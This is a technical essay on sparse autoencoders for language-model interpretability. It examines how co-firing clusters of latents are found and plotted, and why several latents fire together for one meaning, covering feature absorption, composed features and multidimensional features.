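# Small clusters of co-firing sparse autoencoder latents as interpretable subspaces

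## Sparse autoencoder latents and the space a few of them span

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a language model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which it updates from layer to layer. The autoencoder approximates this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each item in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers mostly interpret latents one at a time, by gathering the passages on which a latent is active and writing a label for what they have in common.

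Some latents tend to be active on the same tokens, in groups of two to a handful called co-firing clusters. The relative strengths of the latents in a cluster seem to carry meaning. For example, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" are both active on phrases such as "many of", and their relative strengths shift as the quantity grows. If this holds up, labeling the two latents separately misses the information in their relative strengths, and it may be better to interpret the small space that their directions span.

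### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, first turns each token into a vector, the embedding. Each layer then computes a further vector and adds it to the running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. After k layers the stream at one token is

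x = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

where e is the embedding and each o is the output of one layer. Layers communicate only through this sum. Because every layer takes in the stream through a linear map, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour as it was. The four-hundredth number in the list therefore has no special standing. Whatever meaning the stream holds is more likely to lie along directions, and someone has to find them.

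The encoder of a sparse autoencoder converts x into a list f of activation strengths, one per latent:

f = σ(Wx + b)

W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets weak responses to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and applied the method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which sets values below a positive threshold to zero, with a separate threshold learned for each latent. With either function, a latent's strength is never negative.

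The decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here c is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Training keeps each direction at length one, so fᵢ is also the length of the vector latent i contributes. The number of latents, n, is called the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072, and the widths in Gemma Scope range from about 16,000 to about a million.

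With more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write x as a sum. A penalty on activity selects among them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the squared error, S measures how active the latents are, and λ sets the price. Bricken and colleagues took S to be the sum of the strengths, the L1 penalty. Lieberum and colleagues counted the latents above zero, the L0 penalty. The choice matters to anyone who wants to interpret relative strengths. L1 makes every unit of strength costly and so pulls strengths down, while L0 costs the same for a faint latent as for a strong one. The average count of active latents on a token is itself known as L0. For the standard dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom give a figure of about 80.

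Early papers used "feature" both for the units of the dictionary and for the properties that the language model represents. Lieberum and colleagues reserved "latent" for the dictionary units, which is a useful distinction. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, so a latent may match a feature, cover part of one or merge several. When two latents fire together, this is primarily a fact about the dictionary, and further evidence is needed to show that the language model combines anything in the same way.

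### Two assumptions behind single labels

Labeling latents one by one assumes that each concept has one direction. This assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes in terms of features as directions. When several features are present, the model adds their directions, each scaled by the feature's value. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features occur at once. This is called superposition, and sparse autoencoders are meant to undo it. In the ideal case, according to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), each feature corresponds to a single decoder vector and each example activates only the vectors for the features it contains.

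Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, later decided that its definition had combined two claims. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its content. He thought the linear behaviour was much more fundamental, and it doesn't require features to be one-dimensional. A feature could occupy a plane, with different directions for different values, and still add to other features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) argues that some multi-dimensional features are irreducible, meaning that they can't be adequately split into separate one-dimensional features.

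Giving each latent its own label also assumes that latents are independent. Bricken and colleagues explain that researchers want this independence because the volume of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model. They see no way to understand such a space except through independent components that can each be understood alone. Without independence, researchers would have to study latents in combination, and even a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs.

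Latents can be independent in two senses. They are statistically independent if the activity of one gives no information about the activity of another, and independent in meaning if each label stays correct whatever else is active. Latents that co-fire are by definition not statistically independent, but they may still be independent in meaning, just as "thunder" and "lightning" often appear in the same article without changing each other's meaning.

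Latents can have independent meanings only if their contributions add, and some evidence suggests that representations do combine this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures closely resembled the vector for the third. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was well above baseline for the model's activations but no better than baseline for the raw pixels. However, two whole objects side by side are an easy case, and the test used dense vectors from a vision model, without a dictionary.

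Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tried something closer to the matter in hand. A shovel is no less a shovel for being yellow, so "yellow shovel" ought to keep the latents that "shovel" activates and add some for "yellow". On synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide dictionaries came close to this. On real language models they did not. The test used 200 nouns, each with up to five adjectives in front, and compared the latents active on the noun itself. The active set changed in ways that fitted poorly with how little the concept had changed for a human reader. (Some autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, so a new one must displace an old one, and these could not pass the test at all.)

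The result is evidence against the idea that the labels of co-firing latents simply add together, but it does not show whether the language model or the dictionary is responsible. The model may represent a yellow shovel as something other than shovel plus yellow, or it may add the two and the dictionary may split the sum differently. The comparison also treats each latent as on or off, so it leaves out relative strength, which the claims about clusters depend on.

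### Local and compositional codes

The question of how a set of units can encode combinations predates sparse autoencoders. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses it using an example of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code has one unit for each of the sixteen combinations, so a red circle activates only the red-circle unit. A compositional code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so a red circle activates the red unit and the circle unit.

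The local code needs more units than the compositional code, but it preserves which color goes with which shape. When a red circle and a blue square appear together, its two active units identify both objects. The compositional code would have red, blue, circle and square active, which fits a blue circle and a red square equally well. However, a person who understands its eight parts understands all sixteen combinations. Olah distinguishes composition from superposition, though people often confuse the two, and argues that they compete for space, because the more freely features combine, the fewer of them a space of a given size can hold.

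Olah's example also suggests that a linear probe can succeed even when the model has no feature for the property being predicted. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to find a direction that predicts some property, and researchers often take its success as a sign that the model has a feature for that property. A probe for "red" would succeed on the local code because it could add up the four units for red shapes, but he does not think that code has a "red" feature.

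A language model and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can differ in whether they represent something compositionally. The model might represent colour and shape separately while the dictionary has a single latent for red circles, or the dictionary might use two latents for something the model represents as one. A co-firing cluster is therefore at most a sign of a compositional code in the dictionary.

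### List, span and cone

On a given token, a cluster C contributes to the reconstruction the vector

r = Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in C

and it is easy to confuse three objects that this formula involves. The list of activation strengths (f₁, f₂, …) is a set of coordinates, and a chart of it gives each latent its own axis at right angles to the rest. The span is the set of all vectors that one can build from the decoder directions with any multiples, positive or negative. It lies in the model's own activation space, where the directions may meet at any angle. The cone is the part of the span that non-negative multiples can reach, and since activation strengths are never negative, r always falls inside it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe reconstructions in the same terms. A token on which several latents of the cluster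 are active is a blend, and their relative strengths fix where in the cone it falls.

To illustrate the difference, suppose one latent has the decoder direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and they are about 53 degrees apart.

| Activation strengths | Contribution r | Length | Angle from the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4.0, 0.0) | 4.00 | 0° |
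| (3, 1) | (3.6, 0.8) | 3.69 | 12.5° |
| (2, 2) | (3.2, 1.6) | 3.58 | 26.6° |
| (1, 3) | (2.8, 2.4) | 3.69 | 40.6° |
| (0, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 | 53.1° |
| (6, 2) | (7.2, 1.6) | 7.38 | 12.5° |

The strengths (3, 1) and (1, 3) give vectors of equal length that point 28 degrees apart. Doubling (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles the length without changing the direction. So the ratio of the strengths determines the direction, and at a fixed ratio the overall strength determines the length.

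These two latents span the whole plane, but the encoder cannot produce negative strengths, so the vectors they can reach form a cone only 53 degrees wide. Reaching the vector (0, 1), for example, would require a strength of −0.75 on the first latent. Covering every direction in a plane takes at least three latents. Plotting strengths on perpendicular axes also distorts distances. The strengths (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 2.83 apart on such a plot, while the vectors they produce are 1.79 apart. Pictures of clusters often plot strengths, as those of Clarke and colleagues do, so the shapes they show may differ from the shapes in the model's own space.

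A wider dictionary could replace the blend with a single latent. A third latent pointing at 12.5 degrees would reproduce (3.6, 0.8) alone. The L1 penalty would fall from 4, the pair's total strength, to 3.69, and the L0 penalty would fall from two active latents to one. But such a latent matches only one ratio of the pair's strengths, and a dictionary of limited width doesn't have room for one for every ratio that occurs.

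The first latent's strength alone gives little information about the direction of r. If that strength is 3, the angle is 0 degrees when the second latent's strength is 0, 12.5 degrees when it is 1, and 40.6 degrees when it is 9. If meaning changes with angle and intensity with length, as Olah's account of a linear multidimensional feature requires, then the meaning depends on the ratio of the two strengths, and neither strength alone determines it. But the same numbers also fit a case where two unrelated features are present, one strongly and one weakly, and each label is correct by itself. The geometry isn't enough to distinguish these two descriptions, because any two numbers contain more information than one of them alone. The choice depends on how the language model uses the ratio and whether the ratio tracks something in the text that the two labels together don't convey.

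## How small co-firing clusters are found and plotted

Before we can interpret a ratio of latents' strengths, we have to choose which latents to look at together. In December 2024, Clarke and colleagues published a way to choose them without deciding in advance what the groups will be about. The method counts how often latents are active on the same tokens, links the pairs that overlap most, and plots the tokens that activate each small group. Several of its settings influence which groups appear and what they look like.

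### From token counts to clusters

The method starts from existing dictionaries for two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries cover layers 0 and 8, with seven widths at layer 8, from 768 to 49,152 latents. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries come from Gemma Scope and have about 16,000 latents each, at layers 0, 12, 18 and 21. The team collected activations in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents were active on each token.

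In GPT-2 Small, a latent counts as active only if its strength is above 1.5, a cut-off meant to reduce noise. This also excludes cases where one latent fires weakly alongside another, so a token on which two latents have strengths of 6 and 1 adds nothing to the count for that pair. The cut-off is the same for every latent, although 1.5 may be weak for one and strong for another.

Next come the pair counts. A token with 30 active latents, which is about average for the wider GPT-2 Small dictionaries, contributes 435 pairs. Raw counts favour the few latents that are active on very many tokens, since these coincide with almost everything. Clarke and colleagues therefore scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity:

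J = (tokens on which both latents are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

The score is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents that always do. Three invented pairs show how it behaves.

| Pair | First latent | Second latent | Both | At least one | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.17 |
| Near-duplicates | 40 | 35 | 33 | 42 | 0.79 |
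| One inside the other | 400 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 0.10 |

In the first row, adding 40 and 30 counts the ten shared tokens twice, so the pair covers 60 tokens and its score is 10/60, or 0.17. In the last row, the narrow latent never fires without the broad one, yet the pair has the lowest score of the three. The team intended this, because a latent that is active nearly everywhere will fire wherever many others do just because it is so broad. But it also weakens the links in a hub-and-spoke cluster. If seven spokes never fire together, at most one of them fires on each of the hub's tokens, so their seven links to the hub can't average more than 1/7.

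Jaccard similarity also doesn't measure whether two latents fire together more often than chance predicts, because it ignores the tokens on which neither is active. The latents in the first row fire on 40 and 30 tokens and share 10, which gives a score of 0.17 whatever the sample size. In a sample of 120 tokens, independent latents with those counts would coincide on 40 × 30 / 120 = 10 tokens on average, so the observed overlap is what chance predicts. The same overlap in a sample of 1,200 tokens would be ten times what chance predicts. Small counts are also a problem, since two latents that each fire once, on the same token, score 1.

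Clarke and colleagues compared co-firing with chance across whole dictionaries. If latents i and j were independent, the share of tokens with both active would be p(i) × p(j), the product of their separate shares. The observed rates vary much more widely than independence predicts. Many pairs fire together less often than predicted, and a smaller number more often. This is good evidence that latents are not independent in general, but it doesn't test the particular links that hold a given cluster together.

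*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* uses a stricter method to link latents. It first correlates latents over random text and keeps the candidate pairs that remain significant after correcting for the very large number of comparisons. Then it fits a regression for each latent to predict its activity from as few of the candidates as possible, with null trials as a control. Two latents are linked if one still helps to predict the other after the regression accounts for the rest, so they would not be linked just because both fire with a third.

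After the Jaccard step, the graph still has a huge number of weak links. Some of the best-connected latents seem to track a token's position more than its content, since their directions resemble the vectors the model uses to mark position. To break the graph up, Clarke and colleagues removed every link below a cut-off, searching for one that left at most 200 latents in the largest connected group. Latents joined by a chain of links belong to the same cluster, even if some of them never fire together.

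There is one cut-off for the whole dictionary, and the most tangled part of the graph determines it. The work on Gemma shows how much this matters. Many of its latents fire together on the marker that opens each text, and these coincidences alone pushed the cut-off very high. The team then left out tokens of this kind, which carry no words, when counting for Gemma. (The GPT-2 dictionaries didn't have the problem, because their training had excluded the marker.)

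Most latents end up with no links, and the post calls these isolated. A latent is isolated when its best link falls below the cut-off, so the number of isolated latents does not measure how many are independent. A limit of 50 instead of 200 would isolate more latents, and a limit of 1,000 would isolate fewer. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the dictionary contains a latent for May, but it is isolated, so a cluster for the months of the year lacks it.

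### How the published examples were chosen

Clarke and colleagues discuss only clusters that made sense to them. For Gemma, they looked through the plots of clusters with five to seven latents and picked out interpretable cases. They say the further examples for both models came from a non-exhaustive search, and they put a selection on a public website. They don't report how many clusters they looked at or how many of those made no sense, so we can't use their examples to estimate how common interpretable clusters are.

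Clusters in Gemma reportedly tend to be less interpretable than those in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma, the latents most active on a cluster's tokens are also less likely to belong to the cluster. I expect the best cases to be most misleading in this situation.

 

Choosing the topic beforehand leaves less room for cherry-picking clusters afterwards. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) collects latents that fire together on a handful of prompts about a chosen relation, such as countries and their capitals. It then switches these groups off or amplifies them, and the model's answers change in predictable ways. Because it uses so few prompts, this method can find only groups relevant to those prompts.

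### Grouping latents by direction

Latents can also be grouped by how similar their decoder directions are, whether or not they fire together. Engels and colleagues did this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

If a feature spans a plane, as a circle of weekdays does, a dictionary with enough latents will spread many of them around the circle, because the sparsity penalty discourages combining latents to represent each point. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, so a chain of high similarities connects the whole set. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained a dictionary of 64 latents, and clustering the active ones by direction correctly separated them into the two planes.

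For GPT-2 Small, the researchers divided about 25,000 latents at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by hand. For Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a similarity below 0.5. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents, and they inspected about 2,000 of these. The weekday cluster appeared over a middle range of cut-offs, while a low cut-off merged all the latents into one group and a high one left every latent unlinked.

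These searches also relied on human judgement. In Mistral, the only clear clusters represented weekdays and months. In GPT-2 Small, the most interesting ones represented weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues also scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters with an automatic test for irreducibility. Of the three they had picked by eye, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. The choice therefore wasn't arbitrary, though the clusters ranked around them had no such obvious interpretation.

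Each method misses groups that the other can find. Grouping by direction misses latents that fire together but point in very different directions. The Mistral procedure's similarity cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so a pair at 70 degrees gets no direct link, however often the two fire together. This probably affects compositional codes most, because there is no reason to expect a latent for colour and a latent for shape to point in similar directions.

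Grouping latents by co-firing misses those that cover different parts of the same concept but rarely fire together. The isolated latent for May is one example. Another is a latent for "one", which is missing from a Gemma cluster for the number words "two" to "ten". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words and ranked the dictionary's latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's. The latent for "one" ranked first, yet it hardly ever fired with the latents in the cluster. The researchers suspect feature absorption, in which one latent takes over part of another's role and the other doesn't fire in those cases. Any method that relies on co-firing would miss relationships hidden by absorption.

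Engels and colleagues suggest combining the two measures, for instance by giving each pair the larger of its cosine and Jaccard similarities. This would find both kinds of group, but it would also add links, which could merge separate groups.

### What a plot of a cluster shows

The simplest way to plot a cluster is as a graph, with a dot for each latent and a line for each link. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about how autoencoders mix up features that occur together, Clarke wrote that the shape of the graph may indicate what the cluster does. Clusters that seemed compositional tended to have a hub and spokes, while clusters on ambiguous words tended to be almost fully connected. He noted one exception, a cluster that seems to encode position within a web address but has no hub. He based this on a small number of clusters that he and his colleagues had already interpreted, so the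 pattern is tentative and needs testing on others.

Most of the interpretation relies on a second kind of plot, in which each dot is a token. A cluster of six latents gives six numbers per token, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the tokens vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each plot shows two of these directions, called components, and leaves out the rest.

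The plot's shape depends on whether PCA runs on the activation strengths, which treats the latents as perpendicular axes, or on the decoded contribution r, which keeps the angles between decoder directions.

Suppose seven latents never fire together. In a PCA on their activation strengths, every token lies on one of seven perpendicular axes, so the plot is a star with an arm for each latent. Seven unrelated latents would produce the same star as latents for the seven weekdays. If all seven fire equally often and equally strongly, the PCA finds six directions with exactly the same spread, so nothing in the data favours plotting one pair of directions over another. In real text, differences in frequency break the tie, and the most common latents tend to have the longest arms in the plot.

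Decoding changes the distances between tokens. For example, seven latents, one for each day of the week, could have decoder directions of length 1 that share a component of length 0.8, while their remaining components, of length 0.6, are evenly spaced around a circle in day order. If each latent fires alone with a strength of 1, the activations of any two tokens from different days are 1.41 apart. After decoding, neighbouring days are 0.52 apart and the days farthest apart on the circle are 1.17 apart. A PCA on the decoded vectors can therefore recover the order of the days even though no token activates two of the latents.

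Engels and colleagues set every latent outside the cluster to zero, decoded the rest and ran PCA on the resulting vectors. The first component mostly reflected overall intensity, so they plotted the components that showed the circles most clearly, usually the second and third.

Clarke and colleagues describe the other option, a PCA on the latent activations themselves. They report that the weekdays form a ring in calendar order and that each weekday latent fires only on its own day. These statements are hard to reconcile, because seven items can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and activations that never overlap give no reason for calendar order to emerge. Weak activity on neighbouring days could explain the order, but the post's description rules that out. They also take the ring as a sign that each latent's direction encodes its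 relation to the other days, which would make sense if the PCA had used decoder directions.

This indirect evidence suggests that the published plots used decoded vectors as input, but doesn't confirm it. Checking the team's released code, sae_cooccurrence, would settle the question.

Decoding and projecting onto two components are both linear, so if a token's strengths lie on a straight line between those of two other tokens, it stays between them whether the plot uses raw strengths or decoded vectors. The order of tokens along a blend of two latents, such as the ones for "some of" and "all of", therefore doesn't depend on which plot is used. Angles, spacing and roundness can change between the two, so any claim that a cluster forms a circle needs the decoded version.

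When only one weekday latent fires on each token, the token is plotted along that latent's decoder direction, at a distance set by its activation strength. A ring in such a plot is evidence of how the dictionary arranges the decoder directions of its weekday latents, but it doesn't show that the latents' relative strengths carry information.

Distance from the centre is also easy to misread. The weekday cluster has a hub latent that fires together with a day's own latent on some tokens. According to Clarke's comment on *Broken Latents*, each latent then fires at about half the strength of the day's latent when it fires alone. A plot of strengths places these tokens closer to the centre, which looks like a weaker or less certain weekday, although the strength is only split between two latents.

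Flattening can also mislead by making a token appear to lie between two arms when its position is due to a third latent, whose axis the plot has compressed. Clarke and colleagues guarded against this by drawing the same plot once for each latent, coloured by that latent's strength. Common words also dominate a PCA, so for a cluster on "first", "second", "third" and so on, they repeated the analysis with prompts that contained each word equally often.

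A plot of a cluster omits everything outside the cluster, whichever components are chosen. In the standard Gemma dictionary at layer 12, about 80 latents are active on an average token, so a plot of a five-latent cluster omits at least 75 of them, along with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Two tokens at the same point on the plot may therefore be far apart in the model's activation space.

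## Why several latents fire for one meaning

The training objective penalizes latent activity, so there must be a reason when two latents fire where one would be enough. Often the reason is that the dictionary is too small to hold a latent for every combination of features. But co-firing also depends on which features occur together in the training text, and some co-firing has little to do with meaning.

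### The price of a combination

Suppose a language model represents "red" and "circle" as perpendicular directions of length one, and adds them to represent a red circle. If the dictionary has a separate latent for each, it reconstructs the sum by activating both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A single "red circle" latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41, which is the length of the sum. Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined latent lowers the L1 penalty by 29 percent. It also lowers the L0 penalty by reducing the number of active latents from two to one, as *Tree SAE* (2026) notes for a red triangle. The L1 reduction grows with the number of attributes, because n perpendicular attributes need a total strength of n with separate latents and √n with a combined one.

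Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 latents if each pair has its own, but only 20 if each colour and shape has its own. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 1,000 and 30. A dictionary with room for 20 latents can hold either every colour and shape or a fifth of the pairs. If it held only pairs, it would reconstruct the other pairs badly. Using a "red circle" latent for a blue circle, for example, recovers only a quarter of the squared length. Unless the sparsity penalty is very high, a narrow dictionary therefore has to represent colour and shape with separate latents that fire together.

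An autoencoder with room for 50 latents could sensibly keep one for each of the 20 attributes and use the other 30 for the most common pairs. A red circle might then activate a single "red circle" latent, while a green hexagon activates two, one for green and one for hexagon, even if the language model treats both shapes the same way.

A combined latent can also fire alongside a latent for one of its parts. If red has a strength of 3 and circle a strength of 1, separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of 4. The penalty falls to 3.41 if the "red circle" latent supplies one unit of each, which adds 1.41, and the "red" latent supplies the other two units of red. The relative strengths of these two latents encode how strong the colour is compared with the shape, even though their labels look redundant.

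### What small autoencoders learn

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether autoencoders learn single attributes or pairs of them. Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", to use the terms of Olah's example. A toy network compressed each input from four numbers to two, placing the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained autoencoders on the compressed vectors. A decoder direction along an axis would match an attribute, and one along a diagonal would match a pair.

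In one data set, the colour and the shape always had equal strengths. Of five autoencoders with the same settings, four found no attribute and the fifth found one. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A commenter on the post pointed out that these data lie entirely on the diagonals, so the colour-shape pairs are the real features, and one of the authors agreed.

The other main data set drew the two strengths independently between 0 and 1, so the points filled a square. The autoencoders still learned pairs almost every time, across a range of learning rates and penalties. This is because four latents along the axes and four along the diagonals can both reconstruct every point exactly, but the diagonal latents have a lower average total strength (0.94 rather than 1.00) and so a lower penalty.

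The diagonal arrangement leads to misleading labels. To rebuild an input with red at 0.9 and circle at 0.3 exactly, the "red circle" latent fires at 0.85 and the "red square" latent at 0.42, even though the input contains no square. Circle and square point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the two latents together reconstruct the input correctly. In this toy case, the pair is the better unit to interpret, because the "red square" label is wrong by itself.

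Anders and colleagues also tried making three quarters of the inputs contain a single attribute. More autoencoders then found the attributes, but not reliably. If the toy network kept the same layout, latents along the axes would now give a lower average sparsity penalty (0.63 against 0.77). Some runs therefore probably reached a worse solution than the objective allowed, so the sparsity penalty alone doesn't explain why they missed the attributes.

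Two colours and two shapes are also an unusual case, because they give as many pairs as attributes. The team expected autoencoders to recover the attributes once each set was large and each pair rare, which agrees with the count of 100 pairs against 20 attributes. *Broken Latents* tested the opposite situation by giving an autoencoder eight latents for only four features, which occurred independently, each on a fifth of the inputs. The autoencoder learned an extra latent for the combination of two features, and whenever that latent fired, the separate latents for those features did not.

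### When one feature always accompanies another

Combined latents normally take extra space in the dictionary, but they take none if one feature never occurs without another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction in its own, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on that word. The dictionary still has two latents, and the sparsity penalty for the word is 1.41 instead of 2. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

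Feature absorption can occur in a toy setting with four perpendicular features and four latents. In one experiment, one feature was active on 25 percent of the inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on the shared inputs, and the decoder direction of the rare feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents didn't change.

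The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 3, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of the latent unrelated to "starts with S", the effect was no longer significant. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it leaves out cases where the broad latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction.

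Absorption can leave a latent out of a co-firing cluster, which could explain why "one" is missing from the cluster of number words. Suppose a broad latent for number words fires with the latents for "two" to "ten", but the latent for "one" has absorbed the broad direction. The broad latent then doesn't fire on "one", so it shares no tokens with the latent for "one" and their Jaccard similarity is zero. A linear probe for number words would still rank the latent for "one" highly, because the probe compares directions, not the tokens on which latents fire.

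Since absorption reduces activity so much, it is puzzling that broad and narrow latents ever fire together. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary under the L1 penalty contains no latent that fires only while another is active, unless their directions coincide. For example, if the directions are perpendicular, we can tilt the narrow latent's direction slightly towards the broad one and lower the broad latent's strength to compensate. This is always possible because the broad latent is on whenever the narrow one is. The reconstruction stays the same and the total strength falls, so the original dictionary wasn't optimal.

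Real dictionaries seem to obey this condition on the kind of text they were trained on. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations on such text, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a grammatical latent was. Counting co-firing on text unlike the training data could therefore turn up hubs and spokes that don't exist on ordinary text. The proof assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, so it doesn't directly cover the dictionaries in Gemma Scope.

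This suggests that a hub is useful when it marks a second property that only some tokens of each day have. Representing all seven days with and without that property would take 14 combined latents, while seven spokes and a hub take eight. If the hub meant only "weekday", the dictionary could drop it and add the shared direction to each of the seven day latents, which would use fewer latents and less activity. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 Small fits this account, since its hub fires on only some of the tokens for each day.

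The calculation changes when several narrow features are present at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model each narrow feature as a shared direction plus a perpendicular remainder of length α. If k of them are present, k separate latents reconstruct the sum exactly at an L0 cost of λk. One latent for the shared direction costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

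λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two features and about 1.1α² for ten. When only one feature is present, as with weekdays, no penalty favors the shared latent. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the broad latent replaces the narrow ones. In their model, a shared latent plus some of the remainders never beats both of the simpler codes on a single input. Yet some of the autoencoders they trained on families of 16 features kept a shared latent alongside the narrow ones, so this calculation alone isn't enough to predict which latents a trained dictionary contains.

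A feature can also cause co-firing when it has no latent of its own. *Broken Latents* describes an autoencoder with five latents for twenty features, in which feature 12 was present whenever feature 5 or feature 7 was. Feature 12 contributed too little to earn a latent. The latents for features 5 and 7 each took on part of its direction, and each fired weakly when feature 12 appeared alone. On such inputs, both labels are wrong and the faint co-firing is the only trace of what is there. When the experimenters used a more important feature as the constant companion, the autoencoder covered all three features with two latents, so the number of latents in a cluster need not match the number of features. (These autoencoders used the same directions for encoding and decoding, which is now uncommon.)

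### A feature with more than one dimension

The discussion so far has assumed that each feature has a single direction. If a feature occupies a plane or a larger subspace, there is no natural set of latents for the autoencoder to learn, and adding more latents keeps improving the objective.

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius one in a plane, and the dictionary has latents pointing at evenly spaced angles in that plane. If a value lies between two latents, firing only the nearest one leaves an error, but firing both reconstructs the value exactly.

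| Latents around the circle | Largest error with one latent | Largest total strength with two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.082 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.020 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.005 |

Halving the error with one latent takes about twice as many latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a general version. For a feature with d dimensions and length t, if at most k latents may fire for it and the error may not exceed ε, the number of decoder directions N satisfies

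N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on the error. With two dimensions and one latent at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. With three dimensions and one latent it quadruples, while with three dimensions and two latents it grows by only 41 percent. Once k reaches d, a set of d perpendicular directions is enough. (This allows negative strengths, so ordinary latents need more directions.)

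The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of directions in its subspace. Seven isolated points on a circle don't meet this assumption, and seven latents could reconstruct them perfectly. The bound also applies only if the number of latents that may fire at once for the feature is smaller than its dimension. A dictionary with 80 active latents per token may well be able to use two of them for a two-dimensional feature, in which case the bound wouldn't apply.

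Even when enough latents can fire, the L1 penalty means that extra directions can lower the loss. Suppose two perpendicular latents encode the vector (3, 3), the objective is half the squared error plus λ times the total strength, and λ is 0.5. The best strengths are 2.5 and 2.5, because the penalty pulls each one down by λ. This leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5), which points along the diagonal and has length 0.71. If a third latent on the diagonal fires with a small strength s, it reduces the error term by about 0.71s and adds only 0.5s to the penalty. The paper proves that any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss in this way, if λ is small enough for all the original latents to fire on some of the inputs. It also shows that rotating a spare copy of an existing latent slightly within the subspace lowers the loss further, so spare copies don't remain identical to the originals.

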